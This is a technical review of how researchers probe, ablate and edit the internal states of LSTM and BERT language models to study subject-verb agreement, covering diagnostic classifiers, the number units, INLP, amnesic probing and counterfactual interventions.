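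Giulianelli and colleagues describe the effect on the agreement test as strong, but the net gain among the original sentences is only three. If the edit changed the outcome for just those three, and each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would be improvements by chance one time in eight. They report only totals, which don't show whether some sentences also went from right to wrong. That would weaken the evidence further.

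The net gain of 18 nonce sentences may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the sentences aren't independent. If they were, 18 changes, all for the better, would happen by chance about once in 262,000 tries. But the nine nonce versions of an original share its word order and grammatical words, so the network is likely to get many of them right or wrong together. The gain would be poor evidence if it came from every version of just two originals, and good evidence if it came from one or two versions of each of a dozen. A breakdown by original sentence would show which is closer to the truth.

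The improvement on nonce sentences is somewhat reassuring, because classifiers that had learned only which nouns tend to occur in certain kinds of Wikipedia sentence would probably not have transferred so well. The classifiers learned from ordinary Wikipedia sentences, all with the same distance between subject and verb. The test sentences come from another source, vary in structure and, in the nonce set, make no sense.

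### What happened to "suggests" and "suggest"

Giulianelli and colleagues print the effect of the edit word by word for one sentence, "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". The subject is "estimate", and there is no attractor, yet the unedited network slightly preferred "suggest". Their table calls the values perplexities, but they are negative numbers that behave like log-probabilities. If they are natural logarithms, they correspond to these probabilities:

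| | "suggests" | "suggest" | Odds for the correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 0.32% | 0.34% | 0.95 to 1 |
| With the edit | 0.34% | 0.16% | 2.1 to 1 |

The edit barely raised the probability of the correct verb, "suggests". It halved the probability of the wrong, plural verb, which accounts for about 92% of the change in the log-odds. The agreement test only checks which of the two forms is more probable, so it can't distinguish a gain for the correct verb from a loss for the wrong one. This is only one example, and the other sentences may have behaved differently.

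The probabilities of the other words in the sentence barely changed. The probability of "in" fell from about 28.9% to 28.1%, and that of "2003" from 1.92% to 1.89%. The probability of "issued", the word right after the subject, stayed the same in every printed digit. This suggests that the researchers edited the state after the network had predicted that word, so the edit affected only the state passed on to later words.

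As a broader check, Giulianelli and colleagues compared the network's perplexity on a small corpus with and without the edit. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts each word on average. They found no strong differences, though they don't report the figures. This makes it unlikely that the edit severely disrupted the network's processing, but an average over many words is too coarse to show whether the edit changed only grammatical number. It could also have changed, for example, the network's predictions about the subject's meaning.

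### How long the edit lasted

They also ran their classifiers on the activations at later words, in sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. Accuracy at the subject necessarily rose, because the edit moves each state towards the answer the classifier should give. But accuracy also stayed higher at the following words, and in some cases the improvement grew.

The LSTM equations alone make some of an edit persist in the cell state. If the forget gate stays at 0.9 for five words, 59% of an edit at the subject remains just before the verb, whether or not any later computation depends on it. A classifier with similar weights will still detect it. An improvement that grows is harder to explain this way, because the forget gate never exceeds 1 and the copied part of the edit can only shrink. The network may have added new content that agreed with the edit, or other differences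 between the sentences may have faded and made grammatical number easier to detect.

The gates provide better evidence that the edit influenced later processing. Giulianelli and colleagues never edited the gates, yet grammatical number became easier to decode from them too. The network recomputes each gate at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state, so the edit's effect must have passed through that computation rather than just staying in the cell state until the end of the sentence. Better decoding from a gate doesn't show, however, that the gate's new value affected the verb prediction.

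### Supplying the correct answer

Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the classifiers can pick up features that are "actually used by the LSTM", rather than patterns in a high-dimensional space that match the labels by chance. They also present the method as a way to improve a language model.

The researchers supplied the correct grammatical number for every sentence, so the network reached 85.4% accuracy only after receiving a hint about the answer several words before the test. Using the method on new text would require already knowing the subject's number, which would make the network's answer unnecessary. Even with the hint, the network was wrong on six original sentences and 90 nonce sentences. The edit may have been too small for those sentences, or a later noun may have undone it. A single step can be too short to change even the classifier's own prediction. In the toy example,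 a state with a score of −2 would move only to about −1.1 and would still count as singular.

The hint also complicates the claim about features. Suppose the researchers had chosen a direction at random and pushed the state along it for plural subjects and against it for singular ones. A random direction is as likely to favor the correct verb as the wrong one, so about half would help the network choose correctly, at least a little, without any classifier. A gain from one set of classifiers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much random directions of the same length would help. Giulianelli and colleagues report no such comparison.

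There is some reason to expect that the classifier's edits would have outperformed random ones. Two random directions in 650 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{650}$, or 0.04, so a random edit would usually have to be about 25 times as long as a perfectly aimed one to have the same effect on the verb. Chance is therefore a poor explanation if the classifier's edits were short, but a more plausible one if they were long, which is another reason the missing lengths matter.

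Reversing the labels would have been at least as useful. The researchers could have pushed plural subjects towards "singular" and singular ones towards "plural", then checked whether accuracy fell. In the toy network, this would move a weakly encoded plural at (0.2, 0.2) to about (−0.1, −0.1) and change "are" to "is". Correct labels can improve only the sentences that the network gets wrong, which were just nine of the originals, while reversed labels could have changed the other 32 as well. The test would have provided much more data and shown whether the edited number determines the verb even when that number is false. Later experiments on other networks included controls for their edits.

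Supplying the answer also makes it hard to tell where the original errors came from. The researchers edited the state at the subject because grammatical number seemed weakly encoded there, and accuracy rose. This is consistent with a poor encoding at the subject, but a strong edit there can also compensate for damage later in the sentence. If a state of +0.3 at the subject drops by 0.5 at the attractor, it ends at −0.2 and the network chooses the wrong verb. Adding 0.3 at the subject raises the final value to +0.1 and corrects the verb, even if the attractor caused the whole error. Edits at several different words would have helped locate the source, but Giulianelli and colleagues report edits only at the subject. For the same reason, the experiment only partly resembles Harding's test for misrepresentation. The improved output is consistent with the state having been wrong, but a large enough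 correction could also hide a fault elsewhere.

A narrower version of their conclusion survives these objections. Moving the state along the classifiers' weights changed the choice of verb several words later, on balance towards the number the researchers had set. Decoding alone could not have shown that. At least part of what the classifiers read therefore probably overlaps with something the network uses to choose the verb. The size and location of that part remain unknown, because the researchers edited all four vectors at once. The edit to the second layer's cell state alone could have produced the whole effect.

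### Corrections during training and without number labels

The Amsterdam group also explored using classifiers to improve networks during training. Hupkes and colleagues cite a 2017 workshop paper by Hupkes and Zuidema that combines diagnostic classification with "symbolic guidance", a phrase from its title. Unlike editing the hidden state, guiding training changes the network's weights. It can therefore produce a network that tracks a chosen quantity, but it can't show whether the original network relied on that quantity.

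Ulmer generalised the 2018 edit into a method called recoding, which corrects the hidden state at every word, during training as well as testing. The update has the same form,

$$h'_t = h_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{h_t} \delta_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $\delta_t$ can be any measure of error. Using a number classifier's cross-entropy for $\delta_t$ gives back the 2018 edit. Ulmer set that option aside because it needs extra labels, and tried measures that a language model can compute from ordinary text. One was based on the probability that the network had given to the actual next word. Others measured how uncertain the network was about its prediction, whatever the next word turned out to be.

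The measure based on the next word has the same problem of giving the network the answer. Ulmer points out that the gradient carries knowledge of the correct word into the state, so the network would have an unfair advantage if it predicted that word again after the edit. The recoded state could therefore affect only later predictions. The 2018 test lacked this separation, because the researchers used a verb's number as the label for the edit and then scored the network on the same verb.

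On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, recoding produced only minor improvements over an ordinary LSTM. Ulmer attributes this to practical difficulties, including the choice of step size, and to the limited effectiveness of the versions tested. Ulmer trained new networks and scored them on every word instead of on agreement, so the experiment does not directly check the 2018 result. But it suggests that gradient edits are much less helpful when the network is not given the answer it will need.

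## Deleting single units

Giulianelli and colleagues edited 2,600 values at once, so their result could not show which ones mattered for the verb. Lakretz and colleagues tested the same English network by fixing the activation of each of the 1,300 units in its two layers at zero, one unit at a time, running the agreement test and then restoring the unit. This kind of ablation needs neither a classifier nor the correct answer. If the network stored the subject's grammatical number in only one or two units, losing one of them would severely reduce its accuracy, whereas losing one of hundreds would hardly matter.

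### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues generated most of their test sentences from short word lists, with 600 sentences for every combination of singular and plural nouns. In the easiest sentences, the verb comes right after its subject ("the boy greets the guy"). Harder sentences put adverbs between the two, and the hardest put a second noun there. Deleting unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, had the largest effect on accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where deleting the unit lowered it by less than ten points.

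| Words before the verb | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100 | – | – |
| the boys | 100 | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
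| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Deleting unit 776 seriously impaired agreement only after plural subjects, and deleting unit 988 did so only after singular ones. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the plural unit and the singular unit, or together the long-range number units. No other single-unit deletion consistently reduced the network's accuracy to about chance on the sentences with attractors.

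After "the boys near Pat", the network without unit 776 was right only 39.9% of the time. The standard error for 600 sentences is about two points, so the network favoured the singular verb rather than guessing. Deleting the singular unit made little difference on the Wikipedia sentences, so a researcher who used only natural text would probably have missed it.

### A number unit word by word

Lakretz and colleagues then plotted the gate and cell values of both units. The table shows these values for the singular unit, 988, over the words "The boy near the cars greets".

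| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | Low, which clears old content | Open | Becomes negative |
| near | High | Partly open | Stays negative |
| the | High | Shut | Stays negative |
| cars | High | Shut | Below −1 |

This is close to the ideal solution that the LSTM equations allow, departing from it only at "near", where the input gate has not fully closed. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns such as "car dealers", in which the second noun determines the number.

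The output gate opens at "cars", just before the verb, and a cell value of −1 gives a hidden value of about −0.76. The unit's outgoing weights to singular verbs are negative, so a negative hidden value raises the scores of those verbs. If the weight were −1 for "greets" and +1 for "greet", the unit would add about 1.5 to the log-odds of "greets" over "greet".

After a plural subject, the input gate of unit 988 stays mostly shut, so the unit stores little. Unit 776 does the reverse. Each unit therefore works like the earlier network B, which marked one grammatical number and left the other unmarked. This explains the uneven ablation results, since setting unit 988 to zero changes little in a sentence where it was already near zero.

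The two units also suppress each other. Each connects to the other's input and forget gates with positive weights, but the stored values are negative, so an active unit tends to close the other's gates.

### Ten short-range units

Deleting either number unit did little harm when the verb came right after its subject, so the network must also keep the subject's number somewhere else. In an earlier classifier test that excluded both number units, Lakretz and colleagues had found evidence that the rest of the state holds this number, but only until the next noun.

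They traced part of this to ten other units in the second layer, whose outgoing weights also separate singular from plural verbs. While the network processes the subject, the subject's number can be decoded from any one of these units with an AUC above 0.9. When a noun of the other number arrives, the AUC falls to zero, which means the unit now encodes the new noun's number.

To test whether the network uses these short-range units, Lakretz and colleagues deleted all ten together, then all ten plus the two number units. Both deletions hurt performance on the easier sentences significantly more than deleting randomly chosen sets of the same size (1,000 random deletions, p < 0.01). The single-unit test had missed the short-range units because the others could compensate when one was deleted.

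### Unit 1150 and the gates

A number unit has to keep its gates set correctly until the verb arrives, no matter how many nouns come first. The network must therefore have a way to distinguish "cars" in "the boy near the cars" from a new subject. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure, which they measured by the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this count rises to six at "teachers" and drops to two at "are".

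A linear regression on the hidden state predicted syntactic depth with an R² of 0.85 on unseen data. The researchers chose test sentences in which depth did not simply rise with position. A few units had weights more than three standard deviations from the average. The researchers deleted these "syntax units" together and compared the damage with that from deleting each of 1,000 random sets of the same size.

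The p-value was below 0.001 for sentences like "the boy near the cars" and 0.052 for sentences like "the boys near the car". The values were 0.011 and 0.034 when these sentences had an extra adverb, and 0.024 for the Wikipedia sentences. All five effects were in the same direction, but only the first is significant under a strict correction for five tests, which requires a p-value below 0.01.

One of these units, 1150, has an unusually clear pattern. Its activity rises from the subject to the verb and drops right afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its weights onto the gates of the number units are extreme compared with those of other units:

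| Target | Onto the forget gate (z-score) | Onto the input gate (z-score) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 776 | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| Unit 988 | 11.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150's activity is positive, it pushes both number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which helps them hold their content. After the verb, its activity turns negative and the push reverses, so the number units can store a new subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that surface shortcuts can't entirely explain how the network handles agreement.

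This is better evidence than a correlation, because the weights are part of the computation that sets the gates. But each gate adds up 1,300 inputs, and unit 1150 supplies only one of them. If the number units depended on it completely, deleting it alone should have been about as harmful as deleting them, yet only 776 and 988 stood out in the single-unit test. The joint ablation can't isolate the effect of unit 1150, because it also removed the other syntax units.

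### Italian, gender and 19 more networks

Two special units in one network could be an accident of training. For *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues used the Italian model that Gulordava and colleagues had released, and trained 19 more on the same text with the same settings but different random starting weights.

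No single deletion reduced accuracy to chance in any of the 20 networks. Deleting unit 815, the most important unit in the released model, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects with a plural attractor. The researchers therefore ranked the units by their individual effects and deleted the top two, then the top three, up to the top ten. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy reached chance after two deletions, and every network reached chance with fewer than four. Further deletions lowered the average to about 10%.

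In 19 of the 20 networks, the top unit had gates that opened at the subject and then preserved its number, as in English. The coding varied, and seven of the 19, including the released model, used one unit for both singular and plural, with positive values for plural and negative for singular in unit 815. The earlier network A has the same design. Setting such a unit to zero harmed plurals far more than singulars, although it should harm both equally. This is apparently because these networks default to the singular without evidence for either number.

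The English network has a similar default. According to *Analysing Neural Language Models*, the part of its prediction that comes from the constants in its gates favours the singular verb in 98.8% of sentences like "the boy near the cars", and in all sentences like "the boys near the car". This makes the English ablation results a little puzzling, because without the plural unit, both the default and the attractor in "the boys near the car" favour the singular, and accuracy might have fallen well below 48%. The constants in the output layer may partly offset this, since on average they favour plural verbs, which were over five times as common in the training text.

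Results for gender agreement were similar. In Italian, an adjective after "is" agrees with the subject in gender, and another noun (an attractor) can interfere with this agreement too. After three deletions, average accuracy was 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52% for the reverse. Accuracy did not fall below chance, so the results showed no sign of a default gender.

### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

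If so few units carry number over a distance, they should be able to hold only one subject's number at a time. The researchers therefore predicted that in "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the network would get "avoids" right and "loves" wrong. When the network reads "girl", those units are still holding the number of "son" for "avoids". The short-range units can't carry the number of "girl" as far as "loves", because "fathers" comes in between.

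The test used four Italian structures, with 4,096 sentences each. The table shows translated examples, with the embedded verb in italics, and the results for that verb when the two subjects differ in number.

| Example | Prediction | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The son says that the boy *loves* | Good | Nearly perfect | Few errors |
| The son says that the friend next to the boy *knows* | Good | Nearly perfect | Few errors |
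| The son that the boy *observes* avoids | None | Better than chance | More errors |
| The son that the girl next to the fathers *loves* avoids | Poor | Worse than chance | Better than chance |

The activity of unit 815 matched the explanation. In the first two structures, it returned to about zero after "says" and then stored the number of the second subject. In the last two, it held the number of "son" up to "avoids". In the final structure, the network usually made the embedded verb agree with the main subject, whose number the unit was carrying.

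More ablations could not have provided this evidence, because fixing a unit at zero damages the network, and the damage itself may cause errors. Here the network was intact and processed grammatical sentences. Distance can't explain its errors either, because it did better on "avoids" than on "loves", even though "avoids" is further from its subject. If unit 815 had seemed important only because zero is an unusual value for it, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

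The predicted failure is not specific to LSTM number units, however. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) reports it in Transformers, which have no LSTM cells to fill up. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that these Transformers were nearly perfect on the shorter nested sentences and that a large model has outperformed people on almost all of these structures. Different mechanisms can evidently produce the same errors, so the failure supports the account of the LSTM mainly in combination with the ablations and the recorded activity.

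Results on artificial languages with deeper nesting give some further support. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) found that LSTMs tended to do well on the outermost and innermost subject-verb pairs but badly on the middle ones. A network with one store for the first subject and another for the latest noun would likely fail on those middle pairs.

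The researchers also asked whether people are limited in the same way. They showed each of 61 Italian students 540 sentences, one word every half second, and asked them to report violations. A third of the sentences had a verb in the wrong number, and a missed violation counted as an error.

As predicted, a difference in number between the two subjects caused more errors on the embedded verb than on the main verb (p = 0.008 for the longer nested sentences). But lengthening the embedded clause did not significantly increase this effect, although it had in the network. People also stayed above chance on the hardest verb, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.028). The researchers suggest that people can perhaps hold the grammatical number of two subjects but would fail at three. These results can't confirm how the network works, because they come from people.

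### Zero, redundancy and sufficiency

Researchers now often avoid setting units to zero. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that zeroing typically produces activations unlike those a network normally has, and considers copying in the value from another input more principled. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends using either a value from another input or the unit's average, since both remove only what varies between inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also tests a constant optimised for the purpose, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) checks its zero-ablation experiments by repeating them with averages.

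Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, raised this objection against the English study itself. They used the same network and sentences but found the important units without deleting any. They started from a word vector halfway between, say, "boy" and "boys", moved it towards the actual noun, and calculated how much each route through the network changed the scores of the two verbs. The same two units ranked highest, but both mattered whether the subject was singular or plural, and even when the verb came right after the subject. Lu and colleagues suspect that zero is not a neutral value for these units.

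The two studies may be compatible. Suppose unit 988 has a hidden value of −0.76 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one. This difference helps the network choose the verb in both cases, so measuring the unit's influence will show that it matters for both. Setting the unit to zero removes the singular signal but doesn't affect plural sentences. Setting it to its average, −0.38, would weaken the signal in singular sentences and add a false one to plural sentences, so it would probably harm both.

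Zero is thus an ordinary value for this unit, so the usual worry about setting a unit to zero applies less here than to a unit that is never near zero. But setting 988 to zero after a singular subject leaves both number units at or near zero, a combination that probably occurs rarely when the network has just read a clear subject.

A more serious limitation is that deleting single units can miss redundant ones. If two units carry the same information and either one is enough, deleting just one will have no effect. The short-range units were close to being redundant in this way. Ranking units by their individual effects, as in the Italian study, doesn't help, because neither unit in such a pair would rank highly. Testing every pair in a network of 1,300 units would take 844,350 ablations, and testing all larger groups would be infeasible.

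Even a clear ablation result shows only that a unit is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Lu and colleagues tested whether the main route they had found was sufficient. This route runs from the subject through both layers and along the second layer's cell state to the verb. They let the subject's number vary along it and held the network's other gates and candidates at their averages. Accuracy on sentences with subjects like "the boy near the cars", averaged over all four combinations of singular and plural nouns, was 70%, compared with 87% for the intact network and 51% when they blocked only this route.

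The paper describes the route as sufficient to maintain performance, which seems too strong given a loss of 17 points. The route also includes all the units in each layer, so the experiment doesn't show how well the network would do with units 776 and 988 alone.

### Right units in wrong sentences

These results conflict with what Giulianelli and colleagues found in sentences where the same network chose the wrong verb. Their classifiers read the whole cell state, and their accuracy fell below chance after the attractor, as if the subject's number had been lost. Lakretz and colleagues report that the number units almost always stored the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They call this a qualitative observation and give no count. They suggest that the short-range units, which by then hold the attractor's number, may cause the wrong verb.

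Both observations could be true because a classifier adds up contributions from many units. Suppose the active number unit contributes +2 to the classifier's score for the correct number, and each of the ten short-range units contributes −0.25. The total is −0.5, so the classifier predicts the wrong number despite the number unit's correct contribution. The network's output layer also adds up contributions from the units, so the network could produce the wrong verb for the same reason.

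The short-range units can't dominate every classifier, though, because they switch to the attractor's number even in sentences where the network succeeds, and there the accuracy of the whole-state classifiers dipped only slightly. The balance must therefore differ from sentence to sentence. The number unit can have the right sign both when the network succeeds and when it fails, but be strong enough only when it succeeds. In the example, a contribution of +3 from the number unit would give a total of +0.5 and a correct prediction.

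Lu and colleagues found a reason why its strength might vary. The attractor's number travels along the same route as the subject's and also affects the number units. In sentences with subjects like "the boy near the cars", only 6% of the other units in the layer pushed harder towards the wrong verb than the first number unit did, and only 15% pushed harder than the second. Interference may therefore weaken the number units directly as well as through the short-range units.

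Blocking the attractor's route raised accuracy from 74% to 94% for singular subjects with a plural attractor, and from 80% to 92% for plural subjects with a singular attractor. Most errors on these constructed sentences therefore seem to come from the attractor, through one path or the other. The 74% baseline is lower than the 87.2% that Lakretz and colleagues report for the same network and type of sentence.

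Neither path explains why the classifiers of Giulianelli and colleagues already did worse at the subject and the word after it. No attractor had appeared yet, so the short-range units should still have held the subject's number and helped the classifiers. In some of those sentences, something must have gone wrong before the attractor. The choice of sentences may explain this. Lakretz and colleagues used a few common nouns with clear singular and plural forms, while the Wikipedia sentences may have included ambiguous or unknown subjects. A weakly encoded subject and interference from an attractor could also occur together.

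Deleting the ten short-range units right after the attractor, only in sentences the network gets wrong, would help distinguish these explanations. If the number units hold the correct number and the short-range units outweigh them, the deletion should correct many verbs. If the network never encoded the subject properly, the deletion should make little difference.

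## Erasing or reversing a decoded feature

Giulianelli and colleagues did not compare their 2018 edit with edits along random directions or towards the wrong number. Between 2020 and 2023, other researchers made these comparisons using new kinds of edit. Some erased a feature and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. Others reversed a feature to see whether the verb changed too.

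They worked on Transformers, mainly BERT, which predicts masked words from the words on both sides. BERT's base version has 12 layers, each with a 768-dimensional vector for every word. Unlike an LSTM, BERT can store the subject's grammatical number in the vectors of several words at once, so the results are only indirect evidence about LSTMs.

### Projecting out a direction

A linear classifier with weights $w$ responds only to the part of a state $h$ that lies along $w$. Subtracting this part gives

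$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

Now $w \cdot h'$ is zero for every sentence, so the classifier always makes the same prediction. This operation is called a projection. Unlike the 2018 edit, which moved states along the same line, a projection doesn't require knowing the correct answer for the sentence being edited.

The table shows the results of applying a projection to the earlier toy state after a plural subject, using the same three equally accurate classifiers. The network's log-odds of "are" still equal three times the first coordinate.

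| Classifier weights | State before | State after projection | Log-odds of "are" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |

If the classifier reads only one coordinate, the other still holds the subject's number, and a new classifier can find it there. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step. They train a classifier, project out its direction, train another on the projected states, and continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. They call this iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. (The nullspace of a classifier is the set of states for which $w \cdot h$ is zero.)

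Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is a method for removing information such as gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. INLP therefore only prevents linear classifiers from detecting the feature, and the later layers of a Transformer may still use it because they are not linear.

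### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT uses six properties of words and phrases. They removed one property at a time from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the intact model was right about 94% of the time. For comparison, they also removed as many random directions as INLP had removed for each property.

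| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (grammatical relation) | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
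| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy did not reliably predict the effect of removing a property. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy, calculated from these figures, is −0.09, and Elazar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.871. Six properties are too few to rule out a sizeable correlation, but the results for phrase boundaries are more convincing. Probes detected the boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, yet removing them did not reduce word accuracy.

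Even that result applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, word prediction suffered more than when they removed random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

The type of damage also gives some information about how BERT uses a property. In the masked version, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate", as one would expect if the edit had removed the information that a grammatical word belonged there.

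As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the property they had removed and retrained its output layer. If the edit had removed only that property, the labels should restore the model's accuracy. They did in most cases, but accuracy recovered to only 73.8% for dependency labels. The test is also rather lenient, because the labels themselves help the model predict the word. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than in the intact model, so the labels could have made up for other damage too.

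### Erasing with fewer directions

A more basic problem with the dependency result is that INLP removed 738 of 768 directions, which leaves little information of any kind for BERT to use. Later methods remove far fewer. Mean projection averages the states for each label and projects out the differences between these averages. For grammatical number, it removes only the direction from the average singular state to the average plural one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as multiple rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less. LEACE, another alternative, provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the feature.

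*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the unmasked experiment for three of the properties. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each removal and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. The intact model scored 94.1%.

| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 types | Part of speech, 12 types |
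|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. In this run INLP needed 779 directions for dependency labels, and removing 779 random directions is enough to erase all 768 dimensions of the state. The random control therefore left no information to compare against. INLP's targeted directions badly damaged the state but left some information, so they must have overlapped.

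Mean projection removed only 41 directions for dependency labels, and removing 41 random directions had almost no effect. The evidence that BERT uses all three properties is therefore stronger than it was in 2020, but the effects are much smaller. Removing dependency labels lowered performance by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP. Most of the loss with INLP probably came from removing other information along with the labels.

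INLP nevertheless remains popular. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning either alternative.

### Reversing a feature

Erasing the subject's number should leave the network undecided between "is" and "are", but heavy random damage could do the same. Reversing the number makes a riskier prediction, namely that the network will consistently choose the wrong verb. The formula needs one extra factor:

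$$h' = h - \alpha\, \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 erases the feature, and setting it to 2 reflects the state across the classifier's boundary. In the toy example, with classifier weights (1, 1) and $\alpha = 2$, the state (1, 1) becomes (−1, −1), and the log-odds of "are" go from 3 to −3.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to agreement in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, without targeting number itself. Their method, AlterRep, takes the directions that INLP finds and pushes the state to a chosen side of each. They cite the 2018 edit as earlier work linking a network's representations to its behaviour.

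In "The skater that the officers love [is/are] happy", the missing verb comes after the relative clause, so it should agree with "skater". The researchers edited BERT's state at the missing verb to encode that it was still inside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, this edit should make it favour "are", to agree with "officers". The sentences used to find the directions for the edit were all in the past tense, where most verbs have the same form in the singular and plural, so the edit was less likely to change grammatical number directly.

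Before the edit, BERT gave the wrong verb an average probability of 8%, counting only "is" and "are". Editing layer 7 raised this by 14 percentage points. The opposite edit, which correctly encoded the verb as outside the clause, lowered it by at most 2 points. The probability was already low, however, and the reduction reached 16 points in sentences that BERT had originally got wrong.

The controls make this result more persuasive than the size of the effect alone would. The edit made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number, as expected if it changes only which noun the verb agrees with. Edits along ten random sets of directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well.

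Classifiers could detect clause boundaries in every layer, but only edits to the middle layers had the predicted effects. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because later layers might use the information in a form that linear directions don't capture.

### Reversing the subject's number

In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) reversed subject number itself and got a much larger effect. They used INLP to find eight directions that separate singular from plural subjects, then edited BERT one layer at a time. When they edited every word's vector in layer 8, the share of correct verbs fell from 91.7% to 15.4%, so BERT was mostly choosing the verb form for the opposite number.

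Where an edit worked depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" indicates the subject's number. Editing that word's vector in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Editing "author" had no effect here, either alone or together with "admires". BERT had apparently encoded the number in the vectors of other words as well.

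The initial edits did nothing in layers 10 to 12 because the information about number had moved to a different word, and the original directions no longer matched its encoding. Hao and Linzen then learned new directions from the vectors at the main verb, and reversing those in layer 12 lowered accuracy to 7.6%. Without this second test, a researcher could easily have concluded that BERT no longer used a linear encoding of number in these layers.

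The published results use $\alpha = 5$, the strongest setting tested, which reverses the feature's sign and makes its magnitude four times as large. To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted these words as well as before, whereas edits along eight random directions raised its perplexity about 53-fold.

This check is less demanding than it looks because the edit is proportional to how far a vector already extends along the number directions, and a word like "the" may barely extend along them. The result suggests that these directions hold little else about such words, but it doesn't show that the edit left the other properties of nouns and verbs intact. The result for verbs is still strong, and Hao and Linzen found similar effects in 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points.

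### Gradient edits without a correct answer

Projections and reflections work only with linear classifiers. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, returned to gradients, which also work with classifiers that have hidden layers. They kept changing the vectors until the classifier's error stopped falling, whereas the 2018 work took only one step.

They also used ambiguous sentences to avoid giving the model the answer. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [was/were] falling", "were" is right if she saw both of them, and "was" is right if "the dog was falling" is a separate statement. For each of 243 such sentences, they edited BERT's vectors towards each structure separately. One kind of probe predicted how many branches separate two words in the sentence's parse tree, the branching diagram of its grammatical structure. Another predicted how deep each word lies in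 the tree.

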